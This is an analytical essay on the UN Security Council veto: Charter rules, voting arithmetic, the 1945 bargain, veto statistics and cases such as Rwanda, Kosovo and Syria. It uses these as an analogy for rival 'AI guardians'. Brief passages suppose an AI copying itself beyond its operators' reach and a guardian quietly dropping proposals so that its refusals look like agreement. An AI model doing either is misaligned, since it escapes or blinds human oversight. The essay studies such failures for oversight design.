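# The UN Security Council veto as a precedent for deadlock among rival AI guardians

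## How the veto works and what an AI guardian is

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. Ten of its fifteen member states are elected to two-year terms, and the other five are permanent members. These are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any permanent member can defeat a substantive proposal by voting against it. This power is called the veto, although the word does not appear in the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation. The permanent members had used the veto 320 times by the end of 2025, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report.

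The Council's history is evidence about what happens to collective protection when each of several rivals can block it. The same question would arise if rival states or firms each ran an AI system whose job was to keep humans in control of AI, and each system could stop the others from acting. No such arrangement exists, but there are eight decades of Council votes, failures and improvisations to study.

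### The voting rule

Article 27 of the United Nations Charter divides the Security Council's decisions into procedural matters and all others. A procedural decision needs the votes of any nine members. Diplomats call all other decisions "substantive", and these need nine votes that include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A permanent member's negative vote counts as a veto only if the proposal has nine votes in favor, because a proposal with fewer would fail anyway.

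In the Council's long-standing practice, a permanent member that abstains or stays away does not block a decision, although "concurring votes", taken literally, would mean five votes in favour. A permanent member can therefore let through a proposal it dislikes without endorsing it. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, points out that this interpretation was far from obvious at the start: one commentator in 1945 thought the question open, and another in 1946 assumed that an abstention would defeat a motion. In 1950, the practice allowed the remaining members to pass resolutions on the Korean War while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over China's seat. In principle, nine elected members could now carry a resolution while all five permanent members abstained.

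The veto does not apply to procedural votes. *Article 27*, the United Nations' own study of the Council's early practice, classes as procedural such decisions as adding an item to the agenda, setting the order of items and adjourning a meeting. A permanent member therefore cannot by itself keep a subject off the agenda. In July 1946 the Soviet Union voted against letting Canada take part in a discussion of atomic energy and argued that the question was substantive, and so subject to the veto. Nine members had voted in favour, and the Council's president invited the Canadian representative to the table.

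Someone has to decide which matters are procedural. The governments that sponsored the Charter maintained in 1945 that this preliminary question was itself open to the veto. A permanent member could therefore cast one negative vote to establish that a matter was substantive and another to defeat it. James reports that the Council has not voted on such a preliminary question since 1959.

The veto has serious consequences because it can block decisions that would be legally binding. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, which can include sanctions, cutting communications and the use of force. The Council can also make recommendations, which are not binding. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote and none has a veto, can discuss almost anything and make recommendations, which need a two-thirds majority when peace and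 security are at stake. It cannot oblige a state to impose sanctions or send troops. The Charter also requires the Assembly to refer questions that need action to the Council, and to make no recommendation on a dispute the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks. After a veto, the UN can therefore still discuss the situation but cannot compel states to act, and the situation continues unless someone acts by another route.

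### The arithmetic of the rule

Rushdi and Rushdi (2023) show in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* that the Security Council's voting rule, a majority requirement plus a veto for permanent members, is equivalent to an ordinary weighted vote with no separate veto rule. Each permanent member has a weight of 7, each elected member has a weight of 1, and a proposal passes if its supporters' weights add up to at least 39.

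| Supporters | Total weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five permanent, four elected | 35 + 4 = 39 | Passes |
| Five permanent, three elected | 35 + 3 = 38 | Fails |
| Four permanent, ten elected | 28 + 10 = 38 | Fails |

To derive these numbers, we can give each permanent member weight *w* and each other member weight 1, and call the quota *q*. A resolution backed by all five permanent members and four others must pass, so *q* is at most 5*w* + 4. With only three others it must fail, so *q* is greater than 5*w* + 3. In whole numbers, *q* is therefore 5*w* + 4. A resolution backed by everyone except one permanent member must also fail, so 4*w* + 10 must be less than 5*w* + 4, which means *w* is greater than 6. The smallest whole number that works is 7, which makes the quota 39. The Council's rule of nine votes out of fifteen, combined with the veto, is therefore equivalent to requiring 39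 units of weight out of 45.

The model treats an abstention as a refusal, so it is exact only when every member votes yes or no. Fifteen members can vote yes or no in 32,768 combinations. The proposal passes in 848 of them, and each permanent member could have reversed the result in all 848 by switching its vote. Each elected member could have done so in only 84. Added up across all ten elected members, that comes to 840, slightly less than the count for one permanent member. If there were no veto and any nine votes sufficed, the proposal would pass in 9,949 combinations, nearly twelve times as many.

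These counts describe the voting rule, but they are a poor guide to how often the Council deadlocks because they treat every combination of votes as equally likely. In practice, governments vote with their allies and negotiate a text before voting on it. The elected members can also block a proposal, but it takes seven of them to deny it the ninth vote it needs.

### The bargain of 1945

The veto replaced a more obstructive rule in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, where nearly every substantive decision needed the agreement of all the members present. James counts up to fifteen potential vetoes in the League's Council and fifty-eight in its Assembly. Japan blocked a resolution condemning its own invasion of Manchuria and then left the League. The United States never joined, though its president had proposed the League, and the League expelled the Soviet Union over its war with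 Finland. The UN's wartime planners wanted fewer vetoes, but they also wanted all the great powers to be members and none to have a grievance against the organisation.

The main Allied governments agreed early on that the great powers should have a veto, but they disagreed about whether a power could use it in a dispute to which it was a party. An American plan of December 1943 would have made any party to a dispute abstain, and Britain and China reportedly took a similar line. The Soviet government refused. It expected to have no friends on the Council, while Washington and London could count on several. Roosevelt also had doubts about making parties abstain. In January 1945 he worried about what would happen if a quarrel between the United States and Mexico came before the Council and the United States could not vote.

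At the Yalta conference the following month, the three leaders agreed on a compromise, the "Yalta formula". A party to a dispute would abstain on decisions about its peaceful settlement but keep its veto over enforcement, including against itself. The U.S. State Department's *Bohlen Minutes* for 7 February 1945 record the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepting these terms because they "fully guaranteed the unity of the Great Powers". The American Senate also wanted the veto, and James is persuasive that the popular story, in which Stalin forced it on reluctant Americans, is wrong.

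When some fifty delegations met in San Francisco that spring to finish the Charter, the smaller states objected that giving five members a special privilege contradicted the "sovereign equality" in the same document. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable home from the Australian delegation, describes New Zealand asking the sponsoring governments exactly which decisions the veto covered. Only Britain answered. The smaller states then sent the sponsors twenty-three questions, which exposed a disagreement among the great powers: Molotov held that they had to be unanimous even for a dispute to be discussed. When Harry Hopkins, President Truman's envoy, raised this with Stalin in Moscow on 6 June, Stalin called it an insignificant matter and gave way.

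Herbert Evatt, who led much of the resistance for Australia, was prepared to accept a veto over the use of force, since the great powers would do the fighting. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he said. His delegation proposed an amendment to exempt the Council's conciliation work from the veto, but it was defeated. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, reported ten votes for, twenty against, fifteen abstentions and five absences, and took this as evidence that most of the conference agreed with him. Evatt was not neutral, but the twenty were a minority of the fifty delegations, and Belgium, Canada and India had abstained after declaring support for his general position. Before the committee voted on the veto itself, Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told the objectors that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have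 to report that they had torn up the Charter, and he tore up his own copy to illustrate this. The committee then approved the veto by thirty votes to two, with fifteen abstentions.

There were two reasons for the veto, and they support slightly different rules. The first was to keep the great powers in the organisation. The sponsors declared that the permanent members could not be expected to accept an obligation to act, in so serious a matter, on a decision they had not agreed to. Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without the veto. The second was to stop anyone from turning the organisation against one of the five, because enforcement against a great power would mean a war between great powers in the UN's name. James quotes the scholars Thomas Weiss and Giovanna Küle, who see little sense in fighting a major power, even over a land-grab, "if the result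 is World War III".

The fear of such a war justifies a veto over military action against a permanent member, but it is much less clear that it justifies a veto over an inquiry into a massacre in a third country. The sponsors argued that an investigation could start a chain of events in which the Council finds a danger, makes recommendations that the parties ignore, and must then either enforce its will or fail in its duty. They held that a power that would be bound at the end of this chain needs a say at the beginning. The argument has some force, but a discussion can start the same chain, and the sponsors did not subject discussion to the veto.

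The argument about membership is stronger but harder to test, because nobody tested the great powers' threat to stay out. James's history suggests that much was negotiable. France at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, and Roosevelt for a time wanted Brazil as a sixth permanent member. James thinks the UN could not have been created without at least three vetoes, for the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Some veto was probably necessary, but the claim that it had to be this broad and held by these five members is much weaker.

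### Why the same five can block any change

Article 108 of the Charter requires two-thirds of the General Assembly's members to adopt an amendment, and then two-thirds of the UN's members, including every permanent member of the Security Council, to ratify it through their own constitutional processes. No state has a veto in the Assembly's vote, but a permanent member can block an amendment by not ratifying it, whereas in the Council it must vote against a proposal to block it.

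The UN Charter can be amended. A 1965 amendment enlarged the Council from eleven seats to fifteen and raised the required number of votes from seven to nine. All five permanent members ratified that change, which left their vetoes intact. They would also have to ratify any amendment that abolished or narrowed the veto, although they have the most to lose from it. Security Council Report therefore expects the veto to survive in its current form for the foreseeable future.

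The delegates at San Francisco saw that a single veto-holder could block reform. As a consolation, they let other states leave if this happened, although those states still could not overrule the veto. The United Nations Yearbook for 1946–47 reproduces a declaration on withdrawal under which a member need not stay in the organisation if an amendment wins the necessary majority but is not ratified.

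### AI guardians and their backers

An AI guardian is an AI system assigned to detect and stop actions that would remove human control, and given some power to do so. Such actions might include an AI system copying itself onto machines its operators cannot reach, or a small group using AI to take over a government. The guardian's powers could range from raising an alarm to cutting off another system's computing power. Its backer is the state or firm that builds, funds, hosts or can alter it. A guardian lacks the independence of a judge with life tenure, because whoever can retrain it or switch it off can influence its decisions, whatever its formal mandate.

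A single guardian would be simpler, but it would have to decide for everyone what counts as preserving human control, which people disagree about. A government that hands much of its military planning to an AI system may see this as an exercise of human authority, while its neighbours see it as a surrender of that authority. Shutting down a competitor's model might protect the public or the backer's market share, and outsiders might not be able to tell which. With only one guardian, its backer would settle all such cases, and no one could catch the guardian's mistakes. People propose several guardians with different backers mainly so that no single system makes the final decision.

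Several guardians need a rule for deciding when to intervene against a threat. They could act by majority, each could be free to act alone, or each could hold a veto, so that none intervenes unless all consent. Mutual vetoes are so far only a possible design, but an example with invented numbers shows their attraction. Suppose five guardians each independently approve a justified intervention 95 per cent of the time and an unjustified one 20 per cent of the time. An unjustified intervention then goes ahead in about 6 per cent of cases under majority rule, but in only about 0.03 per cent under mutual vetoes. The drawback is that mutual vetoes also block about 23 per cent of justified interventions, while majority rule blocks about 0.1 per cent.

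The assumption of independence is important here. If the threat comes from a guardian's own backer, that guardian's consent may be nearly impossible to get, and the reliability of the other four then hardly matters. Stalin and Roosevelt negotiated over much the same case in the winter of 1944–45.

Paralysis is the failure to take protective action because one or more decision-makers can block it, even though most support it. The Security Council is paralysed when one permanent member vetoes a draft that the other fourteen members support, but not when another draft fails because only six members vote for it. Paralysis in this sense can occur even if the blocked action would have failed or started a larger war.

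## What the voting record and statistical studies show

Vetoes cast in open votes are easy to count because the Council's official records show which permanent members cast them. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard handbook on the Council's procedure, publish running tallies on their website, SCProcedure. Its *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) stops at 7 April 2026, and permanent members have blocked two more drafts since. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). On 30 October Russia alone vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Adding these three vetoes, two by Russia and one by China, to the tally gives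 the following totals.

| Permanent member | On UN membership | On all other matters | Total | Of which since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 21 | 23 | 20 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Soviet Union and Russia | 51 | 107 | 158 | 44 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 | 27 |
| All five | 60 | 263 | 323 | 91 |

China's row includes one veto from 1955, when the Republic of China, now based on Taiwan, held the seat.

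Published veto totals vary because analysts count differently. Two or three permanent members sometimes veto the same proposal, so there are more vetoes than blocked proposals. By the end of October 2026, the permanent members had blocked 267 proposals, 222 with a single veto and 45 with two or three.

A smaller discrepancy comes from two votes on who should be Secretary-General, held in private meetings in March 1953 and November 1996. The official communiqués recorded a veto each time without naming the member that cast it, although the Soviet Union later acknowledged the first and the United States the second. SCProcedure includes both in its count of blocked proposals but not in the members' totals. Including them raises the number of vetoes cast by the permanent members from 323 to 325. Security Council Report's figure of 320 for the end of 2025 includes them, while SCProcedure's figure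 of 320 for April 2026 does not. The two figures match only because China and Russia each cast one veto in between.

Veto totals also depend on what counts as one veto. A British government paper, *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015), counts a public negative vote on an amendment or on part of a draft, unless the Council went on to vote on the whole draft and a veto defeated that too. SCProcedure's rules are much the same and can inflate the count slightly. The Soviet Union vetoed both the preliminary question and the draft itself in 1947, over frontier incidents in Greece, and again in 1948, over Czechoslovakia. Each of these drafts therefore appears twice in SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), which lists every blocked proposal up to September 2025 with its subject and the votes for and against.

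### Who has blocked what

Sorting that list by decade, and adding the three drafts of 2026, gives a rough chronology.

| Period | Blocked proposals | On UN membership | On all other matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1949 | 44 | 22 | 22 |
| 1950s | 46 | 28 | 18 |
| 1960s | 19 | 2 | 17 |
| 1970s | 34 | 7 | 27 |
| 1980s | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1990s | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2000s | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 2010s | 22 | 0 | 22 |
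| 2020 to October 2026 | 28 | 1 | 27 |

In the Council's first twenty years, the Soviet Union cast 101 of the 109 vetoes that the records attribute to a member, and the United States cast none. Half of the Soviet vetoes, however, were about which countries could join the UN. Security Council Report counts only 37 of these, but the list of vetoes contains 49 on named applicants and two on amendments about admissions, for a total of 51, the same as SCProcedure's.

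Many of these vetoes repeated the same dispute over membership. The Soviet Union vetoed Italy's application six times between 1947 and 1955. On 13 December 1955 it cast fifteen vetoes, thirteen of them against individual countries. The next day the Council recommended sixteen countries for membership in a single package, including twelve of those thirteen. That week ended one of the Council's longest deadlocks, but a count of vetoes would make it look like one of the worst in the Council's history.

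From 1970 the United States used the veto more often than the Soviet Union, reversing the earlier pattern. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and its sixty-seventh in December 1989, while the Soviet Union cast eleven over the same two decades. Of the fifty draft resolutions vetoed in the 1980s, the United States voted against 46 and the Soviet Union against the other four. Security Council Report, drawing on the legal scholar Michael Scharf, links the change to decolonisation, which brought many new members into the General Assembly and ended its lean towards the West.

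This suggests that the veto count measures a member's isolation at least as much as its willingness to obstruct. A permanent member with enough friends on the Council can keep a proposal short of the votes it needs, without using its veto. The absence of American vetoes before 1970 is therefore weak evidence of American restraint. Proposals can still fail this way. In October 2026, the United States voted against Russia's rival draft on Western Sahara, but its vote did not count as a veto because only three members voted for the draft.

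Of the 27 American vetoes since 1990, 24 concerned Israel and its neighbours or the Palestinians, including Palestine's application for membership in 2024. The 67 vetoes up to 1989 were more varied. Israel and its neighbours or the Palestinians were the subject of 28, while 20 concerned southern Africa and ten concerned Latin America, mainly complaints by Nicaragua and American actions in Grenada and Panama.

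Britain cast 24 of its 30 vetoes on southern Africa, and France cast 10 of its 18. Between 1974 and 1981, Britain, France and the United States jointly blocked ten drafts on South Africa and on Namibia, which South Africa occupied. Security Council Report notes that the three had strong economic ties with South Africa and often argued that punishing it would be counterproductive. They vetoed three drafts on South Africa on 31 October 1977, but did not block the mandatory arms embargo that the Council imposed on it on 4 November. The embargo was one of only two sanctions regimes that the Council authorised during the Cold War. The other was against the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe.

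Britain and France still have the veto, but neither has used it since 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft resolution condemning the US invasion of Panama. The voting record cannot show why. They may have become more restrained, they may now settle their objections in negotiation, or the United States may usually block the proposals they would otherwise have to block themselves.

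Vetoes blocked ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. Moscow cast no publicly recorded veto between February 1984 and May 1993. Security Council Report attributes the decade's low count to American predominance and unusually good relations among the permanent members. It also lists Rwanda, where a genocide took place in 1994, among the cases in which the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action. A low number of vetoes is therefore poor evidence that the Council was protecting people.

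Use of the veto has since risen sharply. Security Council Report counts 36 vetoes on 30 drafts in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014, and 47 vetoes on 37 drafts in the ten years from 2015 to 2024. The number of blocked drafts rose from 1.2 a year to 3.7. The civil war in Syria accounts for much of the increase, with four blocked drafts in the earlier period and 14 in the later one. Without Syria, the rate still more than doubles, from about 1.0 to 2.3 a year.

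China's behaviour has changed as well. It has cast 18 vetoes since 2007, all with Russia. (Security Council Report counts 15 up to the end of 2025, but the list has 16, and China cast two more in 2026.) The two countries do not always vote as a bloc, however. Between 2007 and 2025 Russia vetoed another 22 proposals without China, which abstained on 20 of them and voted for the other two, on Sudan and Ukraine. China seems to share some of Russia's objections but to see no reason to take the blame for a veto when Russia's is enough.

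Permanent members' refusals thus cluster around particular allies, clients and regions, which is a reason to doubt that AI guardians' refusals would be independent of one another's interests. The problem would affect threats from a backer's friends as well as from the backer itself, and an average success rate across all threats would hide it.

The list also shows how much support the blocked proposals had. Between the Council's enlargement to fifteen members and September 2025, permanent members blocked 156 proposals in votes with a published breakdown. In 28 of these, the clearest cases of paralysis, all fourteen other members voted in favour. The United States cast the only negative vote in 24 of them, Russia in three and China in one. At the other extreme, 20 proposals had exactly nine votes in favour, the minimum needed to pass, so losing one supporter would have defeated them without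 a veto.

### Vetoes that nobody casts

The voting record doesn't show which proposals sponsors dropped or weakened because they expected a veto. Diplomats call this the hidden or pocket veto. In April 2026, Bahrain put forward a draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had effectively blockaded. *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reported that the sponsors had repeatedly softened the text, hoping Russia and China would abstain. According to Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the Gulf states had wanted authority to use force to protect the strait, but the draft no longer included it by the time of the vote. Eleven members voted for the weakened draft, two abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it.

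The official record therefore shows one blocked draft and two vetoes, but not the earlier and much larger concession. The result also does not show whether the original draft would have won nine votes. A hidden veto causes paralysis in the full sense only if the abandoned proposal would otherwise have passed, and without a vote, observers can only guess whether it would have.

Hidden vetoes also make trends hard to interpret. Suppose that in each of two decades a permanent member would veto 20 of the proposals that others want to make. In the first decade, the sponsors foresee 16 of these vetoes and drop the proposals, so the record shows 4 vetoes. In the second, they drop only 8, so the record shows 12. Recorded vetoes triple, although the member blocks 20 proposals in each decade.

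Part of the recent rise in vetoes may come from cases in which, twenty years earlier, the threat of a veto would have quietly ended the negotiation. Sievers and Daws (2022) observe in *Vetoes, insufficient votes and competing draft resolutions accentuate divisions within the Council* that some members have become less willing to keep the Council's divisions out of public view. They also point to more polarising subjects, and the comparison between 1990–2014 and 2015–2024 cannot separate the two explanations.

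Hidden vetoes are hard to document. A draft leaves a paper trail only if someone circulates it as a Council document, and sponsors usually don't do this until they expect it to pass. People in the room may remember an explicit threat, but an implicit one is a matter of interpretation. Security Council Report nevertheless proposes that an impartial think tank or university keep a systematic register, based on regular and extensive contact with Council members. For each case, the researchers would establish whether a draft existed and what was in it or, if none was written, what the sponsors had in mind. They would record which permanent member made the threat and how, for example in a closed meeting or a private conversation. If the threat was implicit, they would record the substance of the message. Where accounts conflict, or the permanent member denies having made a threat, they would explain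 the disagreement in the register.

Such a register would be much better than anecdotes, and it might show whether particular members or subjects dominate. It would still depend on diplomats who have reasons to shape the story. A sponsor that failed to find nine votes would rather blame a veto threat, and a permanent member may prefer to keep its objections vague once it knows they are being recorded. The register would also be weakest where the veto has had the most effect. If governments have learned over many years that a subject is hopeless, they don't draft resolutions on it, so no permanent member needs to threaten a veto.

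A log of AI guardians' formal refusals would have the same gap. If one guardian's system for proposing interventions learned which proposals the others reject, it could stop making them, and the drop in refusals would look like growing agreement. To detect this, the system's operators would also need a record of the interventions it considered and dropped, with its reasons.

### Drafts that sponsors expect to lose

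The count can also exaggerate how much the veto prevents, because governments sometimes put a draft to the vote knowing that a permanent member will block it. Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2024) explains that they do so to show support for a cause and to record where each member stood. Russia went further in 2022, telling the General Assembly that vetoes are often the result of "a tactical struggle in the Council" and a wish to make an opponent look bad. Russia had just vetoed a draft on aid to Syria and had an obvious interest in this view, but the practice exists. In such a case the sponsor may have wanted the vote itself, and a veto does not show that a workable measure was possible.

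Rival drafts can also serve as political theatre. On 25 October 2023 Russia and China vetoed a draft on the Middle East that had ten votes in favour, and a Russian draft on the same subject won only four at the same meeting. In April 2024 Russia blocked a draft on weapons of mass destruction in space, and in May its own draft on an arms race in space failed with seven votes for and seven against. The sponsors' intentions are unclear from the votes, since a government may hope that its draft will pass, know that it probably will not, and value the public record either way.

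Veto counts leave out drafts that fail for lack of votes. SCProcedure's *Draft resolutions not adopted since 1990 owing to insufficient votes* (2025) lists 31 of them up to January 2025. Vetoes defeated 67 proposals over the same period, so almost a third of these failures happened without a veto. Some of the 31 may have deserved to fail. Others may have failed because a permanent member persuaded its friends to abstain, which is another way influence can block a draft without appearing in the veto count.

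### Which conflicts the Council takes up

Counting failed drafts also leaves out wars on which nobody proposes a resolution. Political scientists have instead started with a list of conflicts and checked which ones the Council took up. Whether they measure discussion or action matters because the veto does not apply to the agenda, so the Council may discuss a conflict and still be unable to act on it.

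Magnus Lundgren and Mark Klamberg (2023), in *Selective Attention*, studied the Council's attention to armed conflicts between 1989 and 2019. They found that deadlier conflicts received more attention, which contradicts the cruder charge that the Council attends only to conflicts where its powerful members have interests. Conflicts on which the members' interests diverged were also more likely to reach the agenda. A public meeting takes little effort and lets a government embarrass a rival and defend a client, so division can produce more talk even while it makes a binding decision less likely.

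Speed also matters, because if a conflict takes five years to reach the Council, most of the deaths may already have happened. *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub 2020) examines how long civil conflicts took to reach the Council's agenda. Some took days, others took years or decades, and some never reached it. The study uses survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. It estimates a conflict's chance of reaching the agenda at each point after the conflict starts, given that it has not done so yet. The method counts conflicts that never reached the agenda as still waiting, whereas a simple average of waiting times would have to leave them out.

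In a common form of the method, the chance at time *t* is *h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βx*), where *h*₀ is the baseline chance for a conflict of that age, *x* is a characteristic such as the number of civilian deaths, and *β* measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the chance. If *β* were 0.7, each additional unit of *x* would roughly double a waiting conflict's chance of reaching the agenda in the next period.

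Binder and Golub found that the permanent members' interests affected, but did not determine, how quickly civil conflicts reached the Council's agenda. Civilian casualties and effects on neighbouring countries also mattered, as did the interests of the elected members, whom earlier research had mostly ignored. The speed also depended on how much the permanent members disagreed among themselves and how much the elected members did.

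Studies of how the UN then responds find a similar mixture. *Where Do the Peacekeepers Go?* (Michael Gilligan and Stephen Stedman, 2003) found that UN peacekeepers were more likely to be sent to civil wars where more people had died, and less likely where the government had a large army. *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?* (Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt, 2012) found that the severity of international crises from 1945 to 2002 and their potential to escalate explained the UN's involvement better than the permanent members' own interests did.

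Gilligan and Stedman's result about armies is a reason not to blame the veto every time the Council fails to act. A government with a strong army can refuse peacekeepers, and other governments are reluctant to send troops where they may have to fight their way in. The Council would probably stay out of many such wars under any voting rule.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of the veto, because the five permanent members have always had it and there is no comparable Council without one. Researchers can measure whether a permanent member has an ally, a former colony or trade at stake in a conflict, and whether the UN does less in those conflicts. But the UN might do less because that member threatens a veto, because it persuades others to drop the matter, or because others fear a confrontation with it. The correlation would look the same in each case, and abolishing the veto would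 remove the obstacle only in the first.

A weak average effect does not show that the veto is harmless. Most conflicts in a large dataset matter little to any permanent member, so they are poor evidence of what happens when one of them cares intensely. If vetoes and threats decide the outcome of a few very destructive wars, that effect may barely show up in a model that gives each conflict equal weight. This is a serious possibility because recorded vetoes are clustered.

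Scholars disagree about whether selective action is a fault. Critics object that people in equal danger receive unequal protection and that a government with a patron on the Council can expect to escape intervention. Adam Roberts and Dominik Zaum (2008), in *Selective Security*, accept that the Council has provided selective rather than collective security, but they argue that some selectivity was unavoidable and has virtues. Their argument has merit. States have limited troops and money, and a promise to intervene in every war would either be empty or commit them to fights they could lose. An organisation that can decline cases may also keep members who would otherwise leave.

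The argument supports choosing between emergencies much better than it supports the veto. Fifteen members voting by simple majority could also decide that a mission was too dangerous or that a regional organisation was better placed to act. The veto lets one member make that choice against the judgement of the other fourteen, and that member often has an ally to protect.

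## Cases where protection was blocked, withheld or taken without authority

A tally of votes cannot show what would have happened if a blocked proposal had passed. Individual cases allow a better guess, provided they include some in which the veto was not the main obstacle, such as the worst failure of the 1990s.

### Rwanda, 1994

In April 1994 the UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda, supervising a peace agreement between the Hutu-led government and a mainly Tutsi rebel army. After unknown attackers shot down the president's plane on 6 April, Hutu extremists took over the state and organised the killing of Tutsi and of Hutu opponents. They murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on 7 April. Belgium then withdrew its contingent, the best equipped in the force, and urged other governments to withdraw theirs.

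Nigeria circulated a draft resolution to strengthen the force, but the draft had too little support to reach a vote. On 20 April the Secretary-General offered the Council a choice of greatly enlarging the force and giving it power to fight, cutting it to about 270, or withdrawing it completely. The next day the Council voted unanimously for the cut. The United States had lost eighteen soldiers in Mogadishu, Somalia, six months earlier and was about to adopt stricter conditions for supporting peacekeeping. Few other members had troops to offer.

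The veto seems to have mattered little to the UN's inaction in Rwanda in 1994, though Security Council Report blames the threat of one. American opposition would have blocked a larger mission in April, but the Council changed its mind and authorised 5,500 troops on 17 May. Only about 550 were in place in late July, when the genocide was over, because governments had not sent the rest. An inquiry for the UN under Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, later blamed a lack of resources and will.

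Rwanda held an elected seat that year, and its ambassador represented the government that was carrying out the genocide. When the Council voted on an arms embargo on 17 May, Rwanda voted against and lost by fourteen to one. If Rwanda had been a permanent member, its vote would have blocked the embargo.

Estimates differ on how many people a willing Council could have saved. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general in command, believed that about 5,000 capable troops could have stopped much of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that the killers worked faster than an army could fly in, and estimated that even a large American intervention would have saved about 125,000 of the half-million Tutsi who died. Either estimate would have justified trying. Abolishing the veto would probably not have led to an attempt, because most of the Council did not want to intervene. AI guardians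 could fail in the same way under any voting rule if they approved an intervention but their backers declined to supply the computing power or access it needed.

### Kosovo, 1999

By September 1998, fighting between Yugoslav forces and ethnic Albanian rebels had driven more than 230,000 people from their homes in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. The Council called the situation a threat to peace and demanded a ceasefire, but did not authorise force. Russia, which had close ties to Serbia, made clear that it would veto any authorisation. NATO governments expected China to do the same, and they never put a draft to the vote. After peace talks failed, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 and continued for 78 days.

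Two days into the campaign, Russia asked the Council to condemn the bombing as a violation of the Charter and to demand that it stop. China and Namibia voted with Russia, and the other twelve members, seven of them outside NATO, voted against.

Supporters of the war cited this vote as a sign that the Council accepted it. They also argued that Yugoslavia was defying the Council's own demands and that one government's veto should not leave a population to face expulsion or death. Opponents replied that the Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation, and that refusing to condemn a war is different from authorising it. The opponents had the stronger legal argument, because authorising the bombing would have required nine votes and no veto, whereas defeating Russia's draft required only keeping it below nine votes. An independent commission under the South African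 judge Richard Goldstone concluded that the intervention was illegal but legitimate.

The results were also mixed. Serbian forces expelled some 850,000 Kosovo Albanians, most of them after the bombing began, and NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians. Yugoslavia then withdrew its forces from Kosovo, and in June the Council authorised an international force and a UN administration, with China abstaining. Nearly all the refugees went home. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, cited Kosovo as a precedent when he annexed Crimea in 2014.

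Without a veto, NATO might well have found nine votes for force, and the war would have been much the same but lawful. The veto denied NATO permission without reducing its ability to act. It also protected the bombing once it had begun, because Britain, France and the United States could each have vetoed Russia's draft even if it had won nine votes. The default had changed from no intervention to continued intervention. A veto among AI guardians would have the same weakness if one backer could disable a rival's systems alone, because the others would then need a joint decision to stop it, which that backer could veto.

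### Libya, and the vetoes on Syria

In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters in Libya, and a rebellion followed. The Council unanimously imposed sanctions on 26 February. By mid-March Gaddafi's troops were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

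NATO's air campaign kept Gaddafi's forces out of Benghazi, but it continued until rebels captured and killed him in October. Russia and China said that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians to change the government. The complaint had substance, since NATO kept bombing long after the immediate danger to Benghazi had passed. Libya later fell into a second civil war.

Russia and China cast their first vetoes on Syria that same October. President Bashar al-Assad's forces had been killing protesters since March, and European governments had drafted a condemnation that hinted at later sanctions. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council it could not consider Syria separately from events in Libya. Many diplomats and scholars have since treated Libya as the cause of the deadlock over Syria.

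There is good reason to doubt that NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya was the main motive for the Russian and Chinese vetoes on Syria. The two countries had already jointly vetoed drafts on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, using similar arguments about internal affairs. Russia also had a naval facility in Syria and sold arms to its government. The draft they vetoed in February 2012 stated that nothing in it authorised military action, which should have answered any objection based on Libya.

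Russia could answer that the Libyan sanctions had also contained no authority to use force, and that the Council authorised force nineteen days later. The Charter's sponsors had used the same "chain of events" argument to defend the veto in 1945. Libya probably made Russia and China more suspicious and gave them a respectable argument, but they would have had reasons to protect Assad anyway.

By Security Council Report's count, Russia vetoed all 18 of the blocked drafts on Syria, and China joined it on ten. The drafts covered a wide range of measures.

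| Main subject | Period | Drafts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Condemnation, political transition or threat of sanctions | 2011–2012 | 3 |
| Referral to the International Criminal Court | 2014 | 1 |
| Ceasefires or an end to bombing in Aleppo and Idlib | 2016–2019 | 3 |
| Investigating or punishing chemical attacks | 2017–2018 | 6 |
| Aid across Syria's borders | 2019–2023 | 5 |

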